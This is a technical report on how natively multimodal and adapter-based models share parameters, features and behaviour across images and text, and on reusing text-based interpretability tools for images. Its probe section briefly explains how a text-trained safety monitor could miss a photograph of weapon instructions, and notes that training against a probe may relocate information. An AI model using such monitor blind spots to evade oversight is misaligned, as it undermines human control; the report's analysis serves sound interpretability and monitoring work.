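These five pairs of models would be well suited to a direct test of sharing, in which researchers add text directions to image tokens and remove them. If the anchor hypothesis is right, these edits should work best in the models with the longest text-only phase. The test would have to use concepts that all the models have learned well, because the model with no text-only phase was trained on only 100 billion tokens of text, compared with 900 billion for the model with the longest text-only phase.

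### Changing the architecture but not the order

In most comparisons of released models, those that learn images early also lack a vision encoder. Shukor and colleagues kept the order the same in their models with and without an encoder. Across models of 0.3 to 4 billion parameters, prediction error *L* fell with computing power *C* at almost the same rate:

without an encoder: *L* ∝ *C*^(−0.0492)

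with an encoder: *L* ∝ *C*^(−0.0494)

In both cases, ten times as much computing power lowers the error by about 11%. The team also tuned models of about 1.5 billion parameters on questions about images. The model without an encoder scored 47.6% on average, and the one with an encoder scored 46.8%. The architecture therefore seems to make little difference to performance when the training order is the same.

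Brown and colleagues dispute this. With images present from the start and equal computing power, their model without an encoder scored 39.0 on questions about images, while their model with one scored 44.4. At every size they tested, models without an encoder needed about three times as much computing power to match those with one. They suspect that Shukor and colleagues trained the encoder with too low a learning rate. They also point out that Shukor and colleagues averaged the error over captions, text-only data and documents that mix text with images, which can hide a weakness in vision. Brown and colleagues' own models differed clearly in how well they predicted captions of new images but hardly at all in how well they predicted text.

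An encoder's extra parameters do not alone explain its advantage. When Brown and colleagues made the shared transformer larger by the same 0.4 billion parameters, the score on images did not improve. Parameters reserved for image tokens in the first eight layers worked as well as an encoder. Pretraining the encoder separately made no difference as long as the total computing power stayed the same.

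These results matter for the comparison between Chameleon and LLaVA. Chameleon has no encoder and no parameters reserved for images, which could weaken its visual features even if it had learned language first. Differences attributed to the timing of its training may therefore be due to its architecture.

Shukor and colleagues also changed the order of training while keeping the architecture fixed. They compared early-fusion models trained from scratch with ones that started from a language model trained on more than 2 trillion tokens of text. On captions, the models trained from scratch caught up in prediction error after fewer than 100 billion multimodal tokens. On text and mixed documents, catching up could take up to 1 trillion. These prediction errors fit the convergence hypothesis, but two models can predict captions equally well with different features. The models had also received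 very different amounts of training in total.

### Multimodal against text-only pretraining

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran what looks like the most direct comparison of the two kinds of model. They trained one transformer on 520 billion tokens of text plus 520 billion of video, captioned images and other visual data, and another on the text alone. They then connected the text-only model to a vision encoder through an adapter, much as in LLaVA, and tuned both models on the same questions about images. The multimodal model did better with every type of image input they tried.

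Both models in this comparison trained on the same amount of text, but the multimodal model used more compute because it trained on twice as many tokens, and all the extra ones were visual data. Its advantage shows that a large amount of visual training helps, but not that this training has to happen at the same time as language learning. Testing that would require a third model, trained on the text first and then on the same 520 billion tokens of visual data.

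Tong and colleagues did match computing power in another experiment, which bears on the competition hypothesis. They compared models trained on images and text together with models trained on only one of the two. At the largest budget, 10²¹ operations, the joint model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for the text-only model. (Perplexity measures error in predicting text, so lower is better.) The joint model also followed prompts slightly better when generating images than the model trained only for that task (0.622 against 0.598). There was no sign that training on both modalities hurt performance on either.

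The Meta and Oxford team found some competition, but it depended on the images. They compared a model trained on 50 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 50 billion tokens of image data. Natural photographs raised perplexity by 0.075 and video raised it by 0.052. Images of a single plain colour lowered it by 0.211, so visual training can improve a model's language if the images are simple enough. Tong and colleagues suspect that captions do more harm than images, because captions differ from ordinary writing. In their experiments, adding video without text did not harm predictions of web text.

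### What remains of the hypotheses

The competition hypothesis now looks somewhat weaker, since training on both modalities together does little harm to performance on either. But this evidence comes mostly from models with separate feed-forward networks for images and text, or with experts that can specialise. When the Meta and Oxford team made the two modalities share all the feed-forward weights, performance on each was worse than when it was trained alone. Chameleon also shares these weights, so competition could still partly explain why its image and text activations lie so far apart.

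Joint formation gets the most support from the performance results, especially the sharp drop that Brown and colleagues found, but it is not the only possible explanation. Training on images early could also help a model build good features used only for images, which would raise its scores without increasing sharing.

The poor scores of models that start training on images late do not refute the anchor hypothesis. A late start might make images fit into text features, which would increase sharing but could also lose visual detail that words rarely express. Charts and documents depend on such detail, and Brown and colleagues' late models lost the most on questions about them.

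The strongest form of the convergence hypothesis is false, because the order of training clearly affected performance at the training budgets these teams used. A weaker form, in which the differences fade with enough training, fits the catching up that Shukor and colleagues observed.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* offers a different argument for convergence. Adding up to 200 billion tokens of text to a fixed amount of image data improved image generation, even when the model generated images without a prompt. The paper interprets this as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because language may capture some of the same structure of the world that images do. Another of its experiments undermines that interpretation. Image generation improved even more when the team replaced the real text with "words" made of a single repeated letter. These strings contain no information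 about the world, so text can improve image generation without sharing any concepts with images.

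## Do jointly trained models reuse parameters and concepts across images and text?

Images and text can help each other without having any concept in common, so it helps to distinguish three things that a jointly trained model may share. It shares parameters if the same weights process both modalities. It shares features if one direction responds to a concept in both and has the same effect on the output. It shares behaviour if learning from one modality changes what it can do with the other, as when learning to name yellow objects enables it to draw them. Most experiments measure shared parameters or behaviour, which are easier to observe than shared features, but sharing one of the three does not guarantee sharing either of the others.

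### How competition could drive images and text apart

Limited capacity is one reason joint training might produce separate neurons for images and text. A neuron that handles both can't be fully tuned to either, so the total error may be lower if some neurons handle only one modality. But a shared feature uses less capacity than two separate ones, so competition for capacity should mainly separate features that need to work differently for images and text.

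The modalities can also interfere with each other when there is capacity to spare, because training on one changes weights that the other uses. Suppose a layer multiplies every activation *x* by the same matrix *W*. A training step on an image then changes the layer's output for a piece of text by

Δ*y*_text = −*η* *δ*_image (*x*_image · *x*_text)

Here *η* is the learning rate and *δ*_image is the gradient of the image loss with respect to the layer's output. If the two activations are perpendicular, the image update leaves the text output unchanged. The same holds in reverse, so neither modality's updates can harm or help the other.

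In the invented separate-axes model, the dot product of a dog photo with any caption is 100, compared with 109 for the photo with itself. Each update from a dog photo would therefore change the layer's output for every caption almost as much as for the photo. In the shared-axis model, the dot product is 9 for dog captions and 0 for all others. Because of the modality gap, training on dog photos would leave the output for most text unchanged, while the shared dog axis would let dog captions still benefit a little from what the model learns. Competition could thus widen the modality gap in a model such as Chameleon without giving it separate directions for dogs. Separate directions would help further only if images and text required different outputs for dogs.

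*Uni-X* (2025) measures such conflicts during training by comparing the average gradients for text and for image–text pairs in an early copy of a fully shared transformer. The gradients conflict strongly in the first and last layers and less in the middle, so *Uni-X* proposes a design that separates the modalities at both ends and shares the middle layers. Its evidence consists of training efficiency and benchmark scores, as *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* (2026) points out. These results do not establish that reducing the conflict caused the improvement.

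Training a model to generate images can also conflict with training it to understand them. *Beyond Layers* (2026) compares the gradients for these two tasks in Show-o and Janus-Pro, which do both. At the layer and image positions where the conflict was strongest, the cosine between the gradients was −0.42 in Show-o and −0.37 in Janus-Pro. A negative cosine means that a small step to improve generation would make understanding worse. Gradients describe the direction of learning at one moment, so they can't show whether the finished model has separate features for the two tasks.

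### Which weights the modalities can share

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tests parameter sharing directly. The team at Meta and Oxford trained several versions of a transformer, each on 100 billion tokens, half text and half images. The versions differed in whether images and text shared the feed-forward networks, the attention weights and the normalisation after the last layer. The table compares these versions with models trained on only text or only images. Lower values are better in both columns, so a minus sign indicates an improvement.

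| Feed-forward networks | Attention | Final normalisation | Change in text perplexity | Change in image-generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Shared | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Separate | Shared | Shared | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Separate | Separate | Shared | −0.045 | −0.0064 |
| Separate | Separate | Separate | About 0 | About 0 |

Full sharing was harmful, but giving each modality its own feed-forward networks produced a gain. Separating attention as well removed most of that gain. In another version with separate feed-forward networks and shared attention, separating the final normalisation also reduced the gain.

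The team deliberately used trivial data, either plain-colour images or text made of repeated letters, to make the differences between designs as large as possible. The gain of 0.211 matches the team's result for plain colours with ordinary web text, and the gain of 0.0168 matches the result for repeated letters with photographs, so apparently only one modality was trivial at a time.

Shared concepts are unlikely to explain the gain of 0.211, because plain colours have almost no content in common with web text. Here, sharing parameters improved the model's behaviour without shared concepts. Extra training steps are also unlikely to explain the gain, because a control model that processed both modalities but learned from only one had results close to those of the single-modality models. Why learning to generate plain colours should help with web text remains unclear.

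Full sharing increased perplexity by 0.272. Interference between updates is the more likely reason, because image updates can disturb weights used for text however simple the images are. A shortage of neurons is unlikely, since a plain colour should take very little capacity to represent.

The drop from 0.211 to 0.045 is harder to interpret because the version with separate attention changed two things. Images and text no longer shared attention weights, and their tokens could no longer attend to each other. Finding out which change mattered would require a version with separate weights in which tokens could still attend across modalities. All runs also used the same random seed, so there is no estimate of how much perplexity varies by chance. The team's models of the same size trained on ten times as much data had a perplexity of about 16, so even the largest effect in the table is probably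 under 2%.

With separate feed-forward networks, plain colours lowered text perplexity by 0.266 when the model received raw pixels and by 0.211 when it received SigLIP-2 features, so the gain did not depend on a vision encoder pretrained on captions. The gain shrank to 0.024 when the model used one representation to understand images and another to generate them.

Tong and colleagues found the same advantage for separate feed-forward networks with realistic data. Replacing shared networks with one for each modality lowered perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13 and raised a score for following detailed image prompts from 0.45 to 0.47. Extra capacity may explain part of the improvement, because the version with separate networks had 2.3 billion parameters rather than 1.5 billion, although each token passed through the same number in both.

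### How experts divide between images and text

In these experiments, the researchers decided which weights to separate. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to certain feed-forward networks, called experts. The router usually receives only the token's activation and has no rule about modality, so if it sends images and text to different experts, that division comes from training.

Tong and colleagues examined a model with 256 experts per layer, of which 16 process each token. They trained it from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, half of them text and the rest mainly video and captioned images. For each expert, they measured the proportion of text tokens and of image tokens that the router sent to it, and computed

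*S* = (*R*_text − *R*_image) / (*R*_text + *R*_image)

They called an expert a text expert if *S* was above 0.5, meaning that a text token was more than three times as likely as an image token to reach it. They called it a vision expert if *S* was below −0.5 and a multimodal expert if *S* was in between.

Text experts were the largest group and dominated the early layers, while later layers contained more vision and multimodal experts. The team describes this as processing the modalities separately before integrating them. Training penalized uneven use of the experts, but the router still used more of them for text. That fits the team's scaling measurements. With ten times as much compute, the best model size grows about threefold for language but only 2.3-fold for vision, which benefits more from additional data.

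Shukor and colleagues found a somewhat different pattern in a mixture-of-experts version of their model without a vision encoder. It has eight experts per layer, and each token goes to one of them. Their score for a layer is the average over its experts of

1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of an expert's tokens that are text. The score ranges from 0 for an expert that receives equal shares of both modalities to 1 for an expert that receives only one. Specialisation was high in the early layers, lower in the middle and higher again at the end. In their supplementary material, Shukor and colleagues report the same pattern with a second measure, which compares the number of tokens each expert receives with an even distribution. They also found several experts that processed tokens from both modalities.

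In both studies, early layers separate the modalities and some later experts serve both. Their scores are not directly comparable, because an increase in vision experts could make a layer either more or less specialised overall. The image input may also explain some of the difference. Tong and colleagues' model receives images that SigLIP 2 has already processed, so its early layers may need to do little further visual processing, whereas those in Shukor and colleagues' model start from pixels.

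Other models show similar divisions. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes strong specialisation by modality in a model whose routing rules do not use modality. *MoEMB* (2026), which adapts a mixture of experts to represent images and text for search, reports that the two modalities use different experts in early layers, share more of them in deeper layers and diverge again at the last layer. This pattern resembles the gradient conflicts in *Uni-X*, which are also strongest at both ends of the network.

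A fixed division between image and text experts seems to work less well than a learned one. Shukor and colleagues compared their model with one that sent all image tokens to one network and all text tokens to another. Learned routing gave clearly lower prediction error on captions and on documents that mix images with text, perhaps because some experts are useful for both modalities. But the fixed version appears to have had only two networks per layer instead of eight, so its smaller total capacity could also explain the result.

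Tong and colleagues also compared which experts process images when the model writes captions and when it generates pictures. In every layer, the correlation between how often the two tasks used each expert was at least 0.90, which they interpret as a unified visual representation. However, both sets of measurements come from image tokens, so the correlation concerns sharing between two visual tasks, not between images and words. It also covers all the experts in a layer, including text experts, which receive few image tokens in either task. This alone raises the correlation, even if the tasks use the vision experts somewhat differently.

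An image token and a word can reach the same expert without activating the same feature. Each expert in Tong and colleagues' model has 512 neurons, and an image patch of a dog could activate different ones from the word "dog". Each token's output also combines several experts. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) found that the top-ranked expert received at most half the weight on average in each of the three models it examined.

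### What happens when the specialised experts are removed

Routing shows which experts process a token, but not whether the model depends on them. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lit Up but Not Needed* by switching off experts in Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and Gemma 4. They first corrected for the imbalance between image and text tokens. Image tokens outnumbered text tokens by 18 to 1 in their Qwen3-VL test, so a simple count made 60% of the experts look almost exclusively visual. Weighting the two modalities equally reduced this to 16%.

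They then defined a stricter set of vision-exclusive experts, which received more than their even share of image tokens and were over ten times as likely to receive an image token as a text token. Qwen3-VL has 727 of these experts, which account for a quarter of all expert selections for image tokens. The table shows the average drop in accuracy on questions about images, in percentage points, when the researchers removed different experts.

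| Experts removed | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-exclusive experts | Under 1 | None (gain of 1.8) | 1.0 |
| All routed experts, at image tokens only | 3.0 | 2.0 | 25.5 |
| All routed experts, at text tokens only | 45 | 37.2 | 37.0 |

The models could do without the vision-exclusive experts, even though these experts processed detailed parts of the image and produced outputs of ordinary size. Removing them did no more damage than removing the same number of experts at random. However, reading text in pictures depended on experts at the image tokens in all three models.

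In Qwen3-VL, images and text share some experts, but the model's answers depend much more on what those experts do with text than on what they do with images. Of the experts that image tokens used most, 424 also processed text. Removing these 424 only at image tokens lowered scores by 1 point, while removing them only at text tokens lowered scores by 30. Removing them at text tokens also lowered scores on a science test without images by 22 points.

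Much of the specialisation may come from how developers train routers, usually with a penalty or correction that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. When Ge and colleagues removed this correction from Kimi-VL, the number of vision-exclusive experts fell from 144 to 53 without any change in behaviour. They conclude that balancing produces much of the specialisation. *MoEMB* found specialisation without a balancing penalty during its adaptation phase, although it could have begun in the model being adapted.

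These removals limit what we can infer from routing in natively multimodal models, but they do not show that such models can also do without their vision experts. Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL are adapter-based, and their vision encoders may already have done most of the visual processing. Shukor and colleagues' model has no such encoder, so it may depend more on its vision experts. Nobody seems to have repeated the removal test on it.

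### Separate weights can still bring images closer to text

If a model can use the same experts differently for images and text, it might also form similar representations of them in different weights. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*. They extended Qwen3-1.7B, a language model already trained on text, to read and generate images as raw pixels. They call the resulting model native because it has no pretrained vision encoder or image tokeniser, but in this report's terms it is early-fusion, not natively multimodal.

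They compared three ways of dividing the weights. In the shared design, the language model processes everything. In the design split by modality, the language model processes text, and a second, randomly initialized set of weights processes all image tokens. In the design split by task, the language model processes text and the images it is meant to understand, and the second set processes only the images being generated. Tokens processed by different sets of weights can still attend to each other. The table gives scores for questions that depend on visual and spatial detail, for following image prompts, and for how much people are predicted to like the pictures.

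| Design | Training | Visual questions | Following prompts | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | One task per model | 60.72 | 51.16 | 7.05 |
| Shared | Both tasks | 61.77 | 51.03 | 5.92 |
| Split by modality | One task per model | 59.54 | 57.55 | 7.72 |
| Split by modality | Both tasks | 57.49 | 63.47 | 7.97 |
| Split by task | Both tasks | 62.38 | 63.96 | 7.90 |

In the shared design, learning to generate images made the model slightly better at answering questions about images. Simple classifiers trained on its activations also recognised objects and estimated depth more accurately. The generated pictures became less appealing, although the model followed prompts about as well as before. So a model can have features that improve one task and still get worse at another that uses the same weights. The design that was split by task avoided this trade-off.

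The design split by modality is the most informative about images and text. Here, learning to understand images made the model's representations of generated images more similar to those of their captions, although the two used separate weights. The team measured this on 5,000 captioned photographs with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Each row of *X* represents an image, and the same row of *Y* represents its caption, with the averages subtracted. A high score means the differences among the images resemble the differences among the captions. Like neighbourhood overlap, the score can't show that images and captions use the same directions, and both invented models would score 1. The result shows that representations can become more alike without shared weights, but not that the model formed shared features.

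Images and text can in principle share features even when separate feed-forward weights process them, so counting shared parameters cannot rule out shared features. Both sets of weights add to a residual stream of the same kind, and attention can carry information between image and text tokens. The image and text feed-forward networks could therefore each learn to add the same "dog" direction, which later layers could use in the same way.

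### Removing a concept from one side of training

On real data, the Meta and Oxford team found that training on captions improved image generation, while training on image generation left captioning and language skills largely unchanged. Real photographs contain many concepts at once, so these results do not show which concepts transferred. The team therefore used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects such as cubes and spheres. They rendered about a million scenes of one to seven objects and controlled the colour, shape, size and position of every object.

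The model trained on these scenes in two tasks. In the understanding task, it received a picture and produced a caption or answered a question. In the generation task, it received a caption and produced the picture. The researchers removed one concept, such as yellow, from one task and kept it in the other. If yellow was missing from generation, the model could still learn to name yellow objects but never practised drawing them. A comparison model was trained with yellow in both tasks, and a control was trained with it in neither. Any advantage the first model had over the control must come from what it learned in the other task.

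| Kind of concept | Examples removed | From understanding to generation | From generation to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yellow, red | No transfer | No transfer |
| Shape | Sphere, cylinder | No transfer | No transfer |
| Relation | Front-left, behind-right | Partial transfer | Almost none |
| Size | Large | Partial transfer | Almost none |
| Count | Four or more objects | Partial transfer | Slight transfer |

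A model that could answer "yellow" when shown a yellow cube was no better at drawing one than a model that had never encountered yellow in training, even though both tasks used the same transformer. Relations, sizes and counts may transfer more easily from recognition to drawing because they require no new visual elements. A model that can already draw cubes in many places may need only the meaning of "front-left" to arrange them correctly, whereas drawing something yellow requires an output that its generation training never included.

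Each test used 100 prompts or questions per concept, so chance could shift an accuracy by about 5 percentage points in either direction. The slight transfer of counting from generation to understanding is therefore uncertain. An AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judged the generated pictures, which is another possible source of error.

Failing to name a colour also does not prove that the model lacked a feature for it. During training, the correct answer to a question about colour was never "yellow", so the model may have learned to avoid that answer. Every question in the test for yellow had "yellow" as its answer, so a model could fail all of them even if it represented the colour correctly at the image tokens.

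A second experiment supports this possibility. The researchers put the missing colours and shapes back into training for 2,000 steps and tested the models every 200 steps. Models that had previously learned to draw a colour or shape learned to name it faster than the control, with an average accuracy 13 to 27 percentage points higher over this period. Having learned to name a colour did not help a model learn to draw it, and having learned to name a shape helped only slightly. Learning to draw had evidently taught the models something useful that did not show in their answers at first. The researchers think this was a set of detailed visual features that the models had not yet connected to words.

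Such a feature would explain why behavioural tests initially showed no transfer, but the faster learning could have another cause. The model had read the word "yellow" in its drawing prompts, while the control had never encountered the word in training. A better representation of the word alone might have sped up learning. Before retraining, researchers could take the direction for "yellow" from the drawing prompts and check whether it is active at the image tokens of yellow objects. They could then add it to the image tokens of a blue cube to see whether the model's later layers process the cube as yellow.

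Good performance at both understanding and generating images would not show that a model uses the same concepts for both, because it could learn to name yellow objects and to draw them as two separate skills. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* cites results from the XTC-Bench benchmark showing that models with high scores on both understanding and generation are not necessarily consistent between the two.

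## What does this mean for interpreting unified models?

Developers call a model "unified" when one network handles several modalities and, usually, generates images as well as analyzing them. Researchers interpreting such a model need to know whether tools built for text also work on its images. That depends partly on whether the model was built from a language model.

A model called "unified" may still have started from a pretrained language model. In *MODUS*, Ye, An and colleagues (2026) describe a model that converts between 15 kinds of data, including text, photographs and depth maps. They built it from BAGEL-7B, which could already read and generate images. BAGEL itself started from a pretrained language model, as do most unified models, according to *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*.

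### What developers disclose

Several current models come with a claim of native or from-scratch training, but the published recipes are thin.

| Model | Description | How images enter | Published training details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Trained from scratch | Raw patches, one matrix | Types of data, cutoff date |
| Other Gemma 4 models | Natively multimodal | Frozen vision encoder | Types of data, cutoff date |
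| Inkling-Small | Encoder-free | Raw patches, four-layer network | 45 trillion tokens of text, audio, images and video |
| Rho-1 | Trained from scratch | Tokens in a shared context window | 19 billion parameters |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Native multimodal support | Not specified | Types of data |

Gemma 4 12B has the best-documented architecture. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), it cuts images into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and turns each patch into a token with a single matrix of 35 million parameters. The larger Gemma 4 models use a vision encoder of 550 million parameters instead. The report lists web documents, code, images and audio as pre-training data, but doesn't give the share of images or say when they were introduced.

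"From scratch" describes a model's starting weights, not the order of its training data. A developer who starts from random weights, trains on text alone for months and then adds images has still trained the model from scratch. Google (2026) states in a training data summary that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. That rules out an older language model as the starting point, but not a text-only opening phase. NVIDIA's *gemma 4 26b a4b it*, a page for a compressed version of one of the larger Gemma 4 models, lists the amounts of text, image and video data as undisclosed.

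The other claims are harder to assess. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* cites Kimi K2.5, Llama 4, Gemini and work by Thinking Machines Lab, the developer of Inkling, as examples of including vision from the beginning. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) introduces a model that generates text, images and video and controls robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* uses "native" for the kinds of input the model accepts. It also describes the model as a combination of Gemini and Google's generative media models, so the word "native" does not show that one network learned everything together.

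Smaller research models are better documented. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports training on 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens, with a single layer in place of a vision encoder. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines native pre-training similarly and computes the loss only on text tokens. Models of this kind would be good for testing whether images and text separate without image generation. In *NeoMME*, Wu (2026) released the weights of two models trained from scratch on text and raw image patches. At 260 million and 800 million parameters, they are small enough to study with little compute.

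### Tools that borrow from text

Of the tools for interpreting these models, a dictionary labelled on text is the most likely to be affected by these differences. Researchers label each entry by looking at the text that activates it most strongly, so the label describes what the entry means in text. If the language model was frozen during image training, the label has a reasonable chance of holding for images too.

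Researchers can train and label a text dictionary just as well for a natively multimodal model, and the labels will be as good for text. But the same layers also learned to process image tokens, and a direction may represent something different in images. For example, an entry labelled "legal contracts" could also respond to closely spaced horizontal lines in photographs, and this second meaning would not show up in the text data.

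Other methods rely on text in less obvious ways. The logit lens is of limited use at positions where the model has learned to predict image codes. Steering with text features depends on later layers processing a direction the same way at image tokens as at text tokens. Comparing a model with its original language model is possible only if the model was built from one.

Attention knockout and activation patching work without inherited features because they compare a model only with itself. A probe trained on labelled images also works without them. It can show that the model's image tokens carry information about dogs, but not that the model uses the same direction for dogs in text.

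### How much of the original model survives

Even when a unified model started from a language model, further training may have changed what it inherited. *TorchUMM* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that runs 15 unified models under the same conditions, and uses it to compare two of them with related models that cannot generate images. One of the two, OmniGen2, uses Qwen2.5-VL-3B to interpret the request and a separate generator to draw the image. The other, Show-o2, uses more of the same network for both interpreting and generating images.

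The researchers took 200 mathematical questions about images and had another AI model rephrase each one twice without changing its meaning. Each tested model answered all three versions. The researchers measured how similar the three answers were, then averaged the model's activations over each answer at every fifth layer and compared those too. OmniGen2 was almost exactly as consistent as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, both in its answers and in its activations. Show-o2 was much less consistent than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its activations for the three versions differed most in the early and middle layers and became only somewhat more alike near the final layer.

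So unification training can leave a model's behaviour nearly intact or change it a great deal. But the test is only indirect evidence for interpretability, because it measures how consistent each model is when a question is reworded, and two models can be equally consistent while using entirely different features. OmniGen2's result is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse a dictionary from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but it doesn't show that the dictionary still fits. Running the dictionary on both models with the same inputs and comparing the reconstruction errors would show whether it does.

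The result for Show-o2 has two further problems. Luo and colleagues name its starting model as Qwen2.5-VL-7B in one place and as the text-only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in another. If Show-o2 started from the text-only model, they compared it with a related model rather than the one it was trained from, and the difference can't measure what unification training changed. Show-o2 also tends to answer very briefly. Its median response to requests for step-by-step reasoning was 5 tokens long, compared with 220 for OmniGen2. If its answers to the rephrased questions were similarly short, the averages would be taken over very few tokens and would vary more for that reason alone.

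Luo and colleagues also measured how closely images and text agree inside three models. The third, MMaDA, builds on the language model LLaDA-8B-Instruct and shares more of its network across tasks than the other two. Each model generated a picture and a text in response to a prompt, then took both as input. The score is the average cosine similarity at the last layer between a picture and its own text, minus the average for mismatched pairs. It was 0.126 for OmniGen2, 0.030 for Show-o2 and 0.019 for MMaDA, so the models that shared more of their network showed less agreement.

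Luo and colleagues soundly conclude that a unified architecture does not guarantee a unified representation, but the three scores are weak evidence that sharing parameters drives image and text representations apart. Each model processed images it had generated itself, and OmniGen2 followed the prompts more reliably. An image that matches its prompt poorly would lower the score even in a model with perfectly shared features. The scores also use raw cosines, which a modality gap can shrink. Luo and colleagues caution that the models differ in starting point, data and method of generation. None of the three is natively multimodal in the sense used here.

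### A text probe applied to pictures

A modality offset can make a probe fail on images even if images and text share the feature perfectly. Suppose researchers train a probe on text to detect a concept. It computes

score(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

and reports the concept when the score is above 0. Text with the concept scores +3, and text without it scores −3. Images use the same direction for the concept, but the modality offset lowers all their scores by 4. An image with the concept then scores −1, and one without it scores −7.

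The probe still ranks images perfectly, since every image with the concept scores higher than every image without it. But no image reaches the threshold, so the probe misses every image that contains the concept. If the concept were instructions for building a weapon, a monitor based on this probe would flag the typed instructions but miss a photograph of them.

Only the part of the offset that lies along *w* causes this:

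shift = *w* · (*μ*_image − *μ*_text)

Here *μ*_image and *μ*_text are the average image and text activations for the same content. If the modality gap is perpendicular to *w*, the probe works on images unchanged, even when the gap is very wide. The overall size of the gap therefore doesn't predict whether a given probe will fail.

Recalibration fixes the shift by moving the threshold for images to −4, or equivalently by adding 4 to every image score. If a fraction *p* of the images contain the concept, their average score is −7 + 6*p*. Subtracting this average from every image score works well when *p* is about half. But when only 5% of images contain the concept, the average is −6.7, so subtracting it leaves images without the concept at −0.3, just below the threshold of 0. If scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5, about 42% of those images would score above the threshold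 despite not containing the concept.

Captioned photographs avoid the problem. If the captions mention the concept whenever the pictures show it, the average caption scores −3 + 6*p*. The difference between the two averages is then −4 for any value of *p*, and nobody has to label the pictures.

Recalibration cannot help if images represent the concept along a different direction than text does. Let *ρ* be the cosine between the two directions, and suppose the concept is equally strong in both. The distance along the text direction between images with and without the concept then shrinks from 6 to 6*ρ*.

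| Input | Concept present | Concept absent | Errors at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +3 | −3 | 2% |
| Images, same direction (*ρ* = 1) | −1 | −7 | 2% |
| Images, partly different direction (*ρ* = 0.5) | −2.5 | −5.5 | 16% |
| Images, perpendicular direction (*ρ* = 0) | −4 | −4 | 50% |

The error rates assume the same random variation as before and equal numbers of images with and without the concept. Moving the threshold has the same effect as shifting every image score equally, so it can't help if the probe doesn't distinguish images with the concept from those without it. In that case, a new probe has to be trained on images. Good ranking is also weaker evidence of shared features than it appears, because a text probe for dogs might rank photographs correctly by responding to grass and leads.

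### Checks for a new model

The developer's training recipe is the place to start, because it determines which later comparisons are possible. It helps to know which weights training started from, when images were introduced, what information image tokens carry, and whether the loss includes those tokens. If the weights are public but the recipe is not, the weights can be compared with those of likely parent models, since a model tuned from another often stays measurably close to it. If the recipe remains unknown, it is safer to assume that labels given to features based on text do not apply to images.

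The next step is to measure the modality offset at each layer using captioned photographs. The markers at an image's boundaries need a separate average from the patches because they can hold quite different information. Images without content serve as a baseline.

After removing the offsets, researchers can train a dictionary on both modalities and look for shared entries. They should label each entry twice, once from its images and once from its text, and count it as a candidate only if the labels agree. In Qwen2.5-VL, the two labels often disagreed.

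Candidate shared features need two causal tests, one that edits image tokens along directions found in text and one that edits text tokens along directions found in images. Success in one test doesn't imply success in the other. For example, a direction found in dog photographs might combine a general dog feature with one for fur texture, so adding it to a sentence could have effects that the text direction never has. Edits along random directions serve as a control.

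The last check is to trace how image content reaches the text. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) is a useful starting point for Gemma 4 12B and Inkling-Small. It compares each model's activations at the image tokens when the same picture comes with its own caption, with other captions or with blank text. In Gemma, changing the text hardly affected these activations in the first 12 of 48 layers, but had a growing effect after that. In Inkling-Small, the activations stayed nearly the same through all 42 layers, with slight differences from layer 10.

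Harwath and colleagues also tested whether the early layers need to combine modalities. They used 1,142 questions that require both a picture and a sound recording. They processed the question, picture and recording separately up to a chosen layer, then joined them for the remaining layers. Accuracy stayed close to normal (40.4% for Gemma and 43.8% for Inkling-Small) when they joined the inputs by about layer 12. When they joined them later, Gemma fell to the chance level of 25% and Inkling-Small to about 37%.

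The early layers of both models therefore behave much like a vision encoder, which affects where to look for shared features. Even at layer 10, the best of the first 12 for image tasks, Gemma's activations gave only 53.7% accuracy in identifying cat and dog breeds, compared with 92.9% for SigLIP 2. A dictionary trained at that layer would probably miss many concepts that words can name. But images and text can still share features when the model processes them separately, because two inputs can use the same direction without exchanging any information.

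### If one token carries the picture

A single-token route, like the one through Chameleon's end-of-image token, would make inspection much easier. A probe could read one vector per picture instead of 1,024, always at the same position. A dictionary trained on that token would not have to use most of its entries for background patches such as sand and sky. Because patching the token can change the answer, researchers would also know they were examining something the model uses.

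Harwath and colleagues found a similar pattern in Inkling-Small. They compared activations from joint and separate processing. After layer 12, the activations differed sharply at the tokens between segments but stayed similar at the tokens for the picture, sound and question. They infer that the model stores combined information mainly in these boundary tokens. However, they did not block attention to the boundary tokens, so it is unknown whether the answer depends on them. Accuracy fell by only about 7 percentage points when the inputs were joined late, which suggests that the model has other ways to combine them.

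The case against relying on such a route is stronger. A short round of tuning removed Chameleon's dependence on its end-of-image token, so a probe placed there could fail after an ordinary update. Training a model to avoid setting off the probe could also move the information elsewhere. Emu3 still drew on its ordinary image tokens for some answers, and the probe would miss details that travel that way. The end-of-image token also comes too late to help with pictures the model generates, because the model has already produced every patch by then.

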